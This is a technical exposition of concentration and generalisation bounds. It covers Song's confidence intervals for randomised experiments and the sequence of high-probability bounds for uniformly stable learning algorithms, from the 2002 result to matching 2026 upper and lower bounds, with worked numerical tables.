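Bardenet and Maillard avoid the problem for sample means. They keep the random conditional variances inside the expectation in their exponential inequality, so they can then control these variances with a second inequality for the squared deviations from the mean.

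Constant limits loosen the bound only slightly for sample means and for differences between group means. Removing units from the pool cannot increase the sum of squared deviations from the pool's mean, so the initial sum limits every later variance. When 30% of a large population is in the sample, the resulting v is only 21% above the mean of V*, which makes the main term of the bound 10% larger than with that mean. The 0.045 in the classifier example uses constant limits of this kind.

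For other functions, the constants can be much worse. If we know only that no swap changes f by more than c, Song's appendix gives R* ≤ c and V* ≤ c²(α₁² + α₂² + …), with one term for each of the n₁ steps. The sum of the α_t² is about n₁n₀/n, so the main term of the bound is twice the bound of Cortes and colleagues. A variance-based bound helps only if we can show that most swaps have small effects.

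### Quantities that the data do not reveal

Even with a complete proof, an experimenter could not compute V* or R*, because they depend on the value of f for subsets that were never chosen. Computing them would require knowing each participant's outcome both with and without treatment, which would already reveal the treatment effect. Song calls V* and R* oracle quantities and leaves it to future work to find replacements that depend only on observed data.

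When numbers have known limits, an analyst can compute a confidence interval for their mean from the observed draws alone. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2021) builds this interval from an exponential supermartingale, replacing the unknown variance with the squared difference between each number and an estimate from the earlier draws. The interval is valid after every draw, so the analyst can decide when to stop by looking at the data. The paper also gives a related method for counts. In one example, an urn holds 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that most are green. Neither method covers a general function of the sample, such as a regression estimate.

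### Least-squares adjustment

Regression adjustment compares the two groups' outcomes using covariates, which are characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age. It fits a separate linear regression in each group and takes the difference between the two intercepts. Song's analysis also covers experiments with more covariates than participants, where many regressions fit the data equally well and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

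Exchanging a treated participant for an untreated one takes four operations, a removal and an addition in each group. Apart from some degenerate cases, each operation changes the group's intercept by

standardised residual × √leverage / (1 − leverage).

The residual measures how badly the regression fits that participant's outcome. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the intercept depends on that participant. The factor multiplying the residual rises from 0.10 at a leverage of 0.01 to 1.4 at 0.5 and 9.5 at 0.9. Covariates that predict the outcome shrink the residuals, but adding covariates can also raise the leverage, so adjustment can make the estimate more or less sensitive to swaps.

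The adjusted estimate is also biased, so its confidence interval needs a third term, B*, to bound the bias. Song derives B* from the average effect of all n₁n₀ possible swaps. For the difference in means, which is unbiased, B* is correctly zero. In general, B*² equals the squared bias plus a non-negative term. Anyone with enough information to compute B* could therefore compute the bias and get a narrower interval.

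### Song's experiments

Song tested the intervals on simulated experiments with 30% of participants treated. The intervals were meant to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time. For each setting, he generated 20 populations with outcomes drawn from a standard normal distribution, and randomly assigned treatment 500 times in each. He used the exact V* and R* for the difference in means, and estimated V*, R* and B* by simulation for regression adjustment.

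The table compares the width of the intervals with the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of the estimation errors.

| Estimate | Participants | Covariates | Coverage | Interval width | Middle 95% of errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 10 | none | 1.000 | 4.41 | 1.90 | 2.3 |
| Difference in means | 640 | none | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| Regression adjustment | 50 | 1 | 1.000 | 2.19 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
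| Regression adjustment | 50 | 19 | 1.000 | 4.81 | 1.86 | 2.6 |
| Regression adjustment | 50 | 354 | 1.000 | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2.2 |

Coverage was at least 0.998 in every setting. These intervals used the V* and R* of each simulated assignment, so the gap in the proof caused no visible failures here. But the intervals were so wide that this was not a demanding test. For the difference in means, the standard interval based on a normal approximation was narrower at every population size. With 640 participants, its width was 0.34 and its coverage was 0.990. With 10 participants, its coverage was 0.945, slightly below the target.

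Some of the excess width would remain in a population of any size. At δ = 0.05, the main term of Song's bound is √(2 log 40) = 2.72 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for a normal variable, so the ratio of the two widths cannot fall much below 1.39. For regression adjustment, the bias term adds more width. With 50 participants and one covariate, the estimate of B* was 0.198, but the observed bias was only 0.011.

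The errors of the adjusted estimate varied most with 5 covariates for 25 participants and 19 covariates for 50. These covariate counts are close to the sizes of the treatment groups, 8 and 15, where a regression can first fit every outcome exactly and leverage is high. The covariates had no effect on the outcomes in these simulations, so adjusting for them could not improve the estimate. Song reports similar results from preliminary runs in which the covariates did affect the outcomes.

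## Removing the square-root-of-n loss from the uniform stability bound

When the training examples are drawn independently, uniform stability γ keeps the expected generalisation gap between −γ and γ, but the bounded-differences argument of 2002 adds a deviation of order γ√(n log(1/δ)). Four papers between 2018 and 2026 reduced the factor of √n, first to at most n^(1/4), then to logarithms of n, and finally to a constant. Like the 2002 bound, their bounds require only uniform stability γ and losses between 0 and L.

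### Choosing the worst run in a stable way

Feldman and Vondrak proved in 2018 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Gen(S) ≤ 8 √( (2γL + L²/n) log(8/δ) ).

The stability term is now of order √(γL) instead of γ√n, which is an improvement whenever γ is larger than L/n. The bound goes to zero as n grows if γ also goes to zero. At γ = L/√n, the stability term falls from √n times γ to n^(1/4) times γ.

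The proof uses a tool from differential privacy to bound the largest gap among many imaginary runs of the algorithm. With L = 1, replacing one example changes the gap by at most c = 2γ + 1/n.

1. Imagine running the algorithm on m independent samples, where m is about (log 2)/δ, or 70 for δ = 0.01. If a single gap exceeded some level t with probability above δ, the largest of the m gaps would exceed t with probability above 1/2, so its expected value would be more than t/2. (Negative values count as zero here.) A single gap therefore exceeds twice the expected maximum with probability at most δ, and it remains to bound the expected maximum.
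2. Picking the run with the largest gap is unstable, because changing one example can change the winner. The proof instead picks a run at random, with probability proportional to exp(εV/(2c)) for a run with gap V. This rule, known as the exponential mechanism, is ε-differentially private. The expected gap of the run it picks is at most (2c/ε) log(m + 1) below the maximum.
3. Now exchange a training example with an independent copy, as in the proof that the expected gap is at most γ. The exchange changes the loss by at most γ and the probability of picking any given run by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected gap of the chosen run is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + γ.
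4. The expected maximum is at most the sum of these two quantities. A small ε makes the choice stable but inaccurate, and a large ε does the opposite. Setting ε = √(c log(m + 1)) balances the two and gives a total of order √(c log(1/δ)).

The extra runs exist only in the proof, so nobody has to train 70 models to use the bound.

In their 2019 paper, Feldman and Vondrák pointed out a much shorter route to the same rate, which divides the sample into blocks of n′ examples each. With the examples outside a block held fixed, the block's contribution behaves like the gap of an algorithm with the same γ and only n′ training examples. The 2002 argument bounds this contribution by about γ√n′ + L/√n′, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the same bound applies to the average over all blocks. The best block size is n′ = L/γ, which gives 2√(γL). For n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, treating the whole sample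 as one block gives a bound of 1.01, while blocks of 100 examples give 0.2.

### Shrinking the sample and the range in turn

Smaller blocks reduce the stability term γ√n′, but they increase the sampling term L/√n′. To avoid this trade-off, Feldman and Vondrák also reduced the range of the losses at each step. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most of order

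γ log n log(n/δ) + L √( log(1/δ)/n ).

If γ is at most about L/√n, this guarantee is as good, up to logarithmic factors, as the one for a model chosen independently of the data.

The range reduction starts from the loss at a fixed test point z. Replacing one training example changes this loss by at most γ, so by McDiarmid's inequality it rarely strays more than about γ√n from its mean over samples, φ(z). Since the function φ does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average over the training examples, with an error of about L/√n. The proof then subtracts φ(z) from the loss and clamps the difference to a range of about γ√n, moving the rare values outside this range to the nearest endpoint.

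The proof alternates the two reductions. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, and ignoring logarithmic factors, three successive rounds look like this:

| Examples | Range of the losses | Sampling error (range divided by √examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 625 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Dividing the number of examples by four halves the range, so every round adds the same error, γ. After about log₄ n rounds only a few examples remain, and the total error is of order γ log n. The other factor, log(n/δ), comes from splitting the failure probability across the blocks and from making the clamping range wide enough to hold with high probability.

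The argument needs a function that averages to zero over fresh examples, but clamping large values can shift this average. Subtracting the new average would restore the zero mean but could double γ in every round. Feldman and Vondrák calculate that this repair would leave an overhead of 2^O(√log n), which grows faster than any power of log n. They instead let the clamping window move with the sample. For each sample, some position of the window makes the clamped function average exactly to zero, and replacing one example moves this position by at most γ. Since the loss and the window both move by at most γ, so does the clamped loss, and γ stays the same in every round.

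### Writing the gap as a sum of n functions

Bousquet and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2020, replaced this recursion with a shorter proof and a better bound. They start from the functions gᵢ of the second-moment argument, which compare the true risk of a model trained without Zᵢ with its loss at Zᵢ. The sum g₁ + … + gₙ is within 2γn of n·Gen(S), and the proof uses three properties of the functions:

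- gᵢ averages to zero over its own example Zᵢ when the other examples are fixed.
- E[gᵢ | Zᵢ], the average of gᵢ over all the other examples, is at most M in absolute value, with M = L.
- Replacing any example other than Zᵢ changes gᵢ by at most β, with β = 2γ.

Their main theorem covers any functions of independent variables with these properties, whether or not they come from a learning algorithm. For every p ≥ 2,

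‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖ₚ ≤ 12√2 · pnβ ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 4M√(pn),

where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is log₂ n rounded up.

One could try to prove such a bound by treating each function separately. With Zᵢ fixed, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the p-th moment norm of gᵢ − E[gᵢ | Zᵢ] by 2β√(np). Adding n of these norms and dividing by n gives 4γ√(np), which is the 2002 rate, including its factor of √n.

Adding the norms does not use the fact that the functions are only weakly correlated. The bound |E[gᵢgⱼ]| ≤ 4γ² for i ≠ j was enough to avoid the factor of √n in the mean square, but higher moments involve products of more than two functions, so the proof needs more structure than this pairwise bound.

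### Nested halving

Suppose n is a power of 2. If it is not, we can add functions that equal zero until their number is a power of 2, which less than doubles n. Group the examples into pairs, the pairs into blocks of four, and so on until one block contains the whole sample. A block at level l has 2^l examples, and the top level is k = log₂ n.

Let gᵢ^(l) be the average of gᵢ over the other examples in its own level-l block. At level 0 the block contains only Zᵢ, so gᵢ^(0) is gᵢ itself. At the top level only Zᵢ is left, so gᵢ^(k) = E[gᵢ | Zᵢ]. Adding and subtracting the levels in between gives a telescoping sum:

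gᵢ = E[gᵢ | Zᵢ] + (gᵢ^(0) − gᵢ^(1)) + (gᵢ^(1) − gᵢ^(2)) + … + (gᵢ^(k−1) − gᵢ^(k)).

The proof bounds each part of this sum over all i.

1. The terms E[gᵢ | Zᵢ] are independent, have mean zero and are at most M in absolute value. By the moment form of Hoeffding's inequality, the norm of their sum is at most 4M√(pn), which becomes the sampling term.
2. The difference gᵢ^(l) − gᵢ^(l+1) captures the influence of the 2^l examples that join the block of Zᵢ at the next level. Each can change gᵢ^(l) by at most β, so McDiarmid's inequality limits the norm of the difference to 2β√(p2^l).
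3. Now consider one block at level l and fix every example outside it. Each of its 2^l differences then depends only on its own example, so they are independent and have mean zero. The norm of their sum grows with the square root of their number. The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, a moment bound for sums of independent variables, limits it to 3√(2p2^l) · 2β√(p2^l) = 6√2·pβ2^l.
4. Level l has n/2^l blocks. Adding their norms gives 6√2·pβn, which is the same for every level.
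5. Adding the log₂ n levels multiplies this by log₂ n. The possible doubling of n at the start accounts for the constant 12√2 in the theorem.

For n = 8, the table gives the bounds in units of 6√2·pβ.

| Level | Examples whose influence on g₁ counts | Blocks | Bound per block | Bound for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Z₂ | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | Z₃ and Z₄ | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Z₅ to Z₈ | 2 | 4 | 8 |

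The log n factor therefore comes from adding the norms of the levels as if they could all reach their largest values on the same samples.

For a uniformly stable algorithm, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most of order

γ log n log(1/δ) + L √( log(1/δ)/n ).

This bound has log(1/δ) where the 2019 bound has log(n/δ). The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, even when the terms are dependent, so the proof doesn't have to divide the failure probability among the blocks or use clamping.

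The theorem also implies the 2018 bound up to a factor of √(log n). The gap cannot exceed L, so the stability term can be capped at L. The smaller of two positive numbers is at most the square root of their product, so the capped term is at most of order √(γL log n log(1/δ)). Bousquet and colleagues suspected that the log n factor in the theorem was unnecessary, because it does not appear in the second-moment bound, and left its removal as an open question.

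### Removing the last logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen answered the question in August 2026. Under the same three conditions, they proved that for every p ≥ 2

‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖ₚ ≤ 16pnβ + M√(2pn).

Their proof handles the interactions between examples at once instead of level by level. It first splits off the part of each function gᵢ that depends only on the example Zᵢ, writing gᵢ = E[gᵢ | Zᵢ] + hᵢ. The terms E[gᵢ | Zᵢ] are independent, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the norm of their sum by M√(2pn). The remainder hᵢ averages to zero over Zᵢ with the other examples fixed, and also over the other examples with Zᵢ fixed.

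**Random signs.** Suppose first that each example is a sign εᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Because hᵢ averages to zero over εᵢ, flipping εᵢ reverses the sign of hᵢ. So hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs, has mean zero, and changes by at most β when one of them flips. Therefore |qᵢ| ≤ (n − 1)β/2. In the simplest example, qᵢ is β/2 times the sum of the other signs. The total F = h₁ + … + hₙ is then (β/2)(Tₙ² − n), where Tₙ is the sum of all the signs. When β = 2γ, this total is n times the quadratic example Q.

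The aim is to show that E[exp(t|F|)] stays below a fixed constant for t = 1/((2e + 2)nβ), whatever n is. Such a bound gives F an exponential tail on the scale nβ, and hence a p-th moment norm of order pnβ. For |x| ≤ 1/4,

eˣ ≤ √(1 + 2x) · exp(4x²).

Applying this to each x = thᵢ and multiplying the results bounds exp(tF) by a product of two factors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates them, leaving two expectations to control:

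E[ (1 + 2th₁)(1 + 2th₂)…(1 + 2thₙ) ] and E[ exp(8t²(h₁² + … + hₙ²)) ].

The second is easier. The square root of h₁² + … + hₙ² has mean at most nβ/2, and flipping one sign changes it by at most β√n. McDiarmid's inequality adds another factor of √n, so the deviations are at most of order nβ, which t allows for.

**Counting fixed points.** For the first expectation, let aᵢ = 2tqᵢ, so that each factor is 1 + εᵢaᵢ. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and consider the random map that sends a sign vector x to the vector whose i-th sign is 1 if Uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. This map leaves the i-th sign of x unchanged with probability (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. The probability that x is a fixed point, meaning that all its signs are unchanged, is the product of these n probabilities. The expected number of fixed points is the sum of this product over all 2ⁿ sign vectors, which equals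 the expectation that the proof has to bound.

With two signs, for example, let a₁ = 0.1x₂ and a₂ = 0.1x₁. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are each fixed with probability 0.55² = 0.3025, and the other two are each fixed with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, so the expected number of fixed points is 1.01.

If the aᵢ were constants, the map would send every vector to the same point and have exactly one fixed point. Here the aᵢ vary slowly, so the map has few fixed points. With c = 1/(2e + 2) ≈ 0.134, every aᵢ is at most c in absolute value, and flipping one sign changes aᵢ by at most 2c/n.

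1. Suppose x is a fixed point, and y differs from x in s places. For y to be fixed too, each of the s corresponding numbers Uᵢ must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), a gap of at most 2c(s − 1)/n.
2. Given that x is fixed, each Uᵢ is still uniform on an interval of length at least 1 − c. The probability that y is also fixed is therefore at most ( 2c(s − 1)/((1 − c)n) )^s.
3. There are at most (en/s)^s vectors that differ from x in s places. Multiplying this by the probability in step 2 cancels n.
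4. Summing over s from 2 upwards shows that, given one fixed point, the expected number of others is at most K = 4e/(2e + 1), or about 1.69.
5. Let N be the number of fixed points. Step 4 implies that E[N(N − 1)] ≤ K·E[N]. Since N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2 for every whole number N, it follows that E[N] ≤ 1 + (K/2)E[N], and therefore E[N] ≤ 2e + 1.

The expected number of fixed points is thus at most about 6.4 for any n. Combining the two expectations gives ‖F‖ₚ ≤ Cpnβ with C below 7.

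To extend the result from signs to arbitrary examples, we draw a second, independent copy Z′ᵢ of each example and toss a fair coin to decide which of the two enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, the sample depends only on n random signs.

Let Qᵢ be half the change in hᵢ when position i switches to the other member of its pair. Because hᵢ averages to zero over Zᵢ, the norm of the original sum is at most twice the norm of Q₁ + … + Qₙ. Flipping the i-th coin reverses the sign of Qᵢ, as the sign argument requires, but for a given set of pairs, the coefficient of that coin in Qᵢ may not average to zero over the other coins. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen subtract this average, apply the result for signs to the remainder, and bound the subtracted part separately by applying McDiarmid's inequality twice. The remainder contributes at most 7pnβ and the subtracted part at most pnβ, so the norm of the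 original sum is at most 16pnβ.

For a uniformly stable algorithm, β = 2γ and M = L. Adding the 2γn by which the sum can differ from n·Gen(S), and dividing by n, gives

‖Gen(S)‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + L√(2p/n) for every p ≥ 2.

Markov's inequality with p = log(e²/δ) turns this into a tail bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Gen(S)| ≤ e · ( 33γ log(e²/δ) + L √( (2/n) log(e²/δ) ) ).

This is of order γ log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n), which Dewasurendra showed is the best possible rate. With the cap at L, it also implies the 2018 bound up to constants, without the extra factor of √log n.

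### The bounds in numbers

The table compares the five bounds at n = 10,000, L = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01. The third column sets all constants to 1, and the last uses the constants from the proofs. Both include the sampling term. The 2002 and 2018 bounds limit only how far the gap can rise above zero, while the others limit its absolute value.

| Bound | Stability term | Constants set to 1 | Actual constants |
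|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.17 | 3.06 |
| 2018 | √(γL log(1/δ)) | 0.24 | 2.93 |
| 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.29 | 144 |
| 2020 | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.45 | 60 |
| 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.07 | 6.0 |

Bousquet and colleagues did not state a tail bound with explicit constants, so the constant 60 comes from applying Markov's inequality to their moment bound with p = log(1/δ).

With constants set to 1, the 2018 bound is smaller than the 2019 and 2020 bounds. At this sample size log n is 9.2, and this factor increases the bound more than the square root in √(γL) does unless γ is small. The 2020 stability term is smaller than the 2018 one only for γ below about 0.0026.

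With the actual constants, every bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing, since the gap can never exceed L = 1. The 2026 bound is about twice the 2002 bound. Its factor of 33 comes mostly from multiplying 2 (from β = 2γ), 2 (from the second copy of the data) and 8 (from the estimates for signs). Applying Markov's inequality multiplies the result by e, so the coefficient of γ log(e²/δ) is about 90.

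Some of this is easy to remove. When δ is at most e⁻² (about 0.135), the moment bound also allows p = log(1/δ), which lowers the 2026 figure from 6.0 to 4.2. But no proof that uses only the three conditions on the gᵢ can reduce the coefficient below about 2, because the quadratic example satisfies all three and has a tail close to 2γ log(1/δ). With a coefficient of 2, the stability term would be about 0.09 here.

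The next table shows how the comparison changes with n and γ, again for L = 1 and δ = 0.01. The last column gives the bound from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the second-moment bound, 16γ² + 2L²/n.

| n | γ | 2002 | 2018 | 2026 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 (1/n) | 0.046 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 (1/√n) | 3.06 | 2.93 | 6.0 | 0.42 |
| 363,000 | 0.0017 (1/√n) | 3.04 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
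| 1,000,000 | 0.001 (1/√n) | 3.04 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

For a very stable algorithm, with γ = 1/n, the 2002 bound is still the best of the five because it has no √n loss and its constants are smaller.

With γ = 1/√n, the 2002 bound stays above 3 for every n, whereas the 2026 bound falls in proportion to 1/√n. The 2026 bound becomes smaller than the 2002 bound at about n = 39,000. It drops below 1 only at about n = 363,000, or 178,000 with the better choice of p.

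When γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality gives a much smaller bound than any of the exponential arguments. But Chebyshev's bound grows much faster as δ shrinks, and the 2026 bound is smaller once δ is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the failure probability needed for 50,000 variants of a model, the 2026 bound falls below 1 at about 2.1 million examples, while Chebyshev's needs 18 million.

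A bound with a logarithm can also beat one without it if its constants are small enough. In an unpublished draft, Xiong, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *An Alternative Analysis of High-Probability Generalization Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, derived the same rate as Bousquet and colleagues by working with exponential moments directly. For L = 1, their bound is

2γ⌈log₂ n⌉(1 + 2.5 log(2/δ)) + √( log(2/δ)/(2n) ) + 2γ.

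This gives 4.0 at the point in the first table, compared with 60 for the 2020 bound and 6.0 for the 2026 bound. With γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, it stays below the 2026 tail bound as stated until n reaches about 2 million. Choosing p = log(1/δ) in the 2026 bound lowers that crossover to about 16,000. The draft's proof leaves the details of one step to a separate note, so its constants are less certain than those in the other bounds.

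## Lower bounds for uniformly stable algorithms

An upper bound for uniform stability covers every algorithm with stability γ, every loss between 0 and L, and every distribution, so a single bad case is enough to show that it cannot be improved. If the gap Gen(S) is at least t with probability at least δ for one such algorithm and one distribution, then no bound below t that depends only on n, L and γ can hold with probability greater than 1 − δ. A lower bound here means a result of this kind, and it does not imply that other stable algorithms have large gaps.

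Feldman and Vondrák note that the sampling term L√(log(1/δ)/n) is necessary even for a constant predictor. The open question was whether the stability term has to grow like γ log(1/δ) or a better proof could reduce it to γ√log(1/δ) or even to γ.

### A quadratic sum with the right tail

Bousquet and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2020. To test their moment inequality for functions gᵢ with parameters M and β, they used the quadratic example with a linear term added. For independent random signs Z₁, …, Zₙ with sum T, they set

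gᵢ = M Zᵢ + (β/2) Zᵢ (T − Zᵢ).

These functions satisfy the inequality's three conditions, and their sum is

F = M T + (β/2)(T² − n).

For p up to n, the p-th moment norm of T is of order √(pn), so the norm of T² is of order pn. The norm of F is therefore at least of order pnβ + M√(pn) once p exceeds some constant. This matches the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen up to a constant factor.

A large moment norm does not by itself guarantee a heavy tail at a given δ, because a few extremely large values could account for it. The Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how rarely a non-negative variable can exceed a fraction of its mean, rules this out. For p ≥ 2 it gives

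P( |F| ≥ ½‖F‖ₚ ) ≥ ( ‖F‖ₚ² / (2‖F‖₂ₚ²) )ᵖ.

Doubling p multiplies the norm of F by at most a constant, so the right-hand side is at least C⁻ᵖ for some constant C. Choosing p proportional to log(1/δ) then shows that |F| is at least of order nβ log(1/δ) + M√(n log(1/δ)) with probability at least δ, for δ from e^(−c₁n) up to a constant.

However, no stable algorithm with bounded losses produces these functions. With β = 2γ, gᵢ can reach γ(n − 1) even without the term in M, but in a learning problem it cannot exceed L. The example shows the moment inequality is sharp, but the generalisation bound could still be too large. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether a stable algorithm with bounded losses could have the same tail.

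### A bounded loss, at constant probability

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs an algorithm with bounded losses. The data lie along 4n² perpendicular directions, each containing two opposite points. These points are at distance L from the origin in half of the directions and 2L in the other half. Each example is drawn uniformly from these points, and its label is the point itself.

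For each direction, the algorithm predicts a position slightly towards whichever of the two points was more common in training. This position is at distance γ from the origin in a short direction and 2γ in a long one. If the two points were equally common, the algorithm predicts the origin. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the true point.

1. The prediction always lies between the two opposite points, so moving it brings one closer and takes the other equally far away. The true risk is 3L/2 on every sample.
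2. The n training examples fall into different directions with probability at least 1/2, whatever the mix of short and long ones. The algorithm has then moved its prediction towards every training example, which lowers each training loss by γ or 2γ.
3. With probability at least 3/32, the sample contains at least √n/2 more short examples than long ones. This lowers the training risk further, by an amount of order L/√n.

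In this version, replacing one example can change a loss by up to 4γ, and losses can reach 4L. Dividing the losses by 4 gives the theorem's lower bound on the gap, γ/4 + L/(32√n), which holds with probability at least 3/64, or about 4.7%. For n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.0028.

The result shows that neither term can vanish, but it leaves the dependence on δ open. Liu and Lu suggested that a stronger estimate of how often random signs are unbalanced might be a first step towards handling small δ. In their construction, this estimate would increase only the sampling term. The algorithm's memory lowers each training loss by at most a fixed multiple of γ, so its contribution stays the same size however unlucky the sample is.

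### The sharp tail

In August 2026, Dewasurendra proved that the stability term does need the factor log(1/δ). There are positive constants c and c′ such that, for every large enough n and every γ between 0 and L, some distribution and some deterministic algorithm with uniform stability γ and losses between 0 and L satisfy

P( Gen(S) ≥ c′ · min{ L, γp + L√(p/n) } ) ≥ e^(−p) for every p from 1 to cn.

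Setting p = log(1/δ) turns the expression inside the minimum into the known upper bound. The algorithm and the distribution depend on n, γ and L but not on p, so the lower bound holds for every p on the same learning problem.

The natural first way to repair the quadratic example is to clip its losses. In that example, the sum of signs T moves the loss by γ|T| and produces a gap of γT²/n. At probability levels around e^(−p), T is of order √(np), so the gap has the required order γp, but the loss moves by order γ√(np).

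If n = 10,000, L = 1, γ = 0.01 and p = 16, then, ignoring constants, T is 400, the loss moves by 4 and the gap is 0.16. If clipping limits the movement to 1, the gap falls to 400/10,000 = 0.04, which equals the sampling term L√(p/n).

This happens for all parameter values. Clipping takes effect once γ√(np) exceeds L, which means p > L²/(γ²n). The stability term γp exceeds L√(p/n) under the same condition, so clipping removes the stability term exactly where it would become the larger of the two.

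### Many rare features

The gap in the quadratic example is the product of a large movement in the loss, γ|T|, and a small imbalance in the training signs, |T|/n. With bounded losses, the movement has to be smaller, so the imbalance has to be larger. If the loss moves by about γp, a gap of order γp requires an imbalance that does not shrink with n, such as 1/4, where 5/8 of the signs agree.

Such an imbalance is far too rare if each example has only one random sign. With 4,096 examples, the probability that at least 2,560 signs are positive is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸. Dewasurendra therefore gives each example an enormous number of independent random signs, called features, so that one of them is unbalanced with a probability he chooses.

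The score of a feature is the sum of its signs over the n training examples. Let s be the smallest possible score that is at least n/4, and let q be the probability that a given feature reaches s. To produce a gap at level p, the construction uses about 8e^(−p/2)/q features, so the expected number that reach s is about 8e^(−p/2).

The algorithm gives each feature a weight that is zero until the score comes within p/8 of s, then rises by γ/2 per unit of score, and levels off at γp/16 when the score reaches s. In the quadratic example the movement of the loss grew from T = 0 onwards, but here the score has no effect on the loss over nearly all of its range up to s.

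The table shows the features for n = 4,096, L = 1 and γ = 1/64, which is 1/√n. The score s is 1,024.

| Level p | Number of features | Score where the ramp starts | Largest weight | Expected number of features that reach 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁵⁵ | 1,022 | γ | 0.0027 |
| 64 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1,016 | 4γ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

For an example with signs xⱼ, the algorithm combines the weights aⱼ into

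H(x) = maxⱼ aⱼxⱼ − maxⱼ(−aⱼxⱼ).

If only one feature has a non-zero weight a, then H(x) is a when that feature's sign is positive and −a when it is negative. The loss is

L/2 − H(x)/4 − (memory term) − (L/4)U.

The memory term works much like Liu and Lu's algorithm. Each example belongs to one of 8n² cells and carries a separate sign, and the algorithm stores the majority sign in each cell. The sampling term comes from U, another random sign that the algorithm does not use in training. Formally, this is a regression problem in which every label is zero and the loss is the absolute error, so the loss equals the prediction.

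A fresh example is as likely as the same example with all its signs reversed, and reversing the signs negates H, so H averages to zero on fresh data. The same holds for the memory term and U. The true risk is therefore exactly L/2 on every sample, so the gap can be large only if the training risk is far below L/2.

### Why the algorithm is stable on every sample

Replacing one training example changes each score by at most 2 and each weight by at most γ. The replacement can change very many weights at once, but the maximum of a list changes by at most the largest change to any entry. H is a difference of two maxima, so it changes by at most 2γ, and H/4 by at most γ/2. If the loss summed the features instead, the possible change would grow with their number.

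The remembered sign in a cell shifts the loss by min(γ/4, L/8), so reversing it changes the loss by at most γ/2. The total change in the loss, including the change from the features, is at most γ. The argument does not use probability, so it also covers samples on which many features have non-zero weights. Dewasurendra confirmed the bound by enumerating every case for three examples with three features and, separately, with three cells. With γ = 0.2, the largest changes were 0.1 from the features and 0.1 from the memory.

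The bound on the loss also holds on every sample. The construction omits levels above L/γ, so no weight exceeds L/16, and the loss lies between 3L/32 and 29L/32.

### Why exactly one feature has to cross

The construction needs a single dominant feature. If many features had the same large weight, almost every example would have a positive sign on one of them and a negative sign on another, so both maxima in H would equal that weight and cancel.

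Crossings typically happen this way because of the number of features. Starting the ramp p/8 below s raises the probability that a feature gains some weight by a factor of less than e^(p/8). The expected number of features on or above the ramp is therefore at most 8e^(−3p/8), which is about 0.02 at p = 16 and smaller for larger p. Because the features are independent, a feature that reaches s is almost always the only one on or above the ramp. With probability at least 6e^(−p/2), exactly one feature reaches s and all the others at its level stay below the ramp.

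For n = 4,096 and p = 16, this bound is 0.0020. An exact calculation gives at least 0.0027, nearly the same as the expected number of crossings.

### Covering all confidence levels with one algorithm

Features built for one value of p produce the right gap only near that confidence level. For smaller p the crossing is too rare, and for larger p the weight has already stopped growing. Dewasurendra therefore includes separate groups of features for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on, up to the smaller of n/64 and L/γ.

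Suppose one feature in a group reaches its largest weight, a. Groups for larger p require much rarer samples, so their weights are almost certainly all zero. Features for smaller p may have non-zero weights, but none above a/4. On the training examples where the dominant feature is positive, at least 5/8 of the total, H is at least a − a/4. On the rest it is at least −a. The average of H over the sample is then at least

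(5/8)(3a/4) − (3/8)a = 3a/32.

Since a = γp/16 and the loss contains H/4, the feature adds at least 3γp/2048 to the gap.

When p falls between two levels, the proof uses the lower one, which is more than p/4, so the stability term shrinks by at most a factor of 4. When p exceeds L/γ, the last group gives a gap of order L. For p below 16, the memory term is enough. With probability at least 15/16, no two training examples share a cell, and the memory term then lowers every training loss by min(γ/4, L/8). This reduction is a constant fraction of min{L, γp} in this range.

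The sampling term must be large on the same samples, so the crossing probability is set at about e^(−p/2), well above the required e^(−p). The sum of the signs U is independent of the features and reaches order √(np) with probability at least e^(−p/8)/8. The product of the probabilities for the crossing, the distinct cells and this sum exceeds e^(−p) for every p ≥ 16.

### The optimal rate

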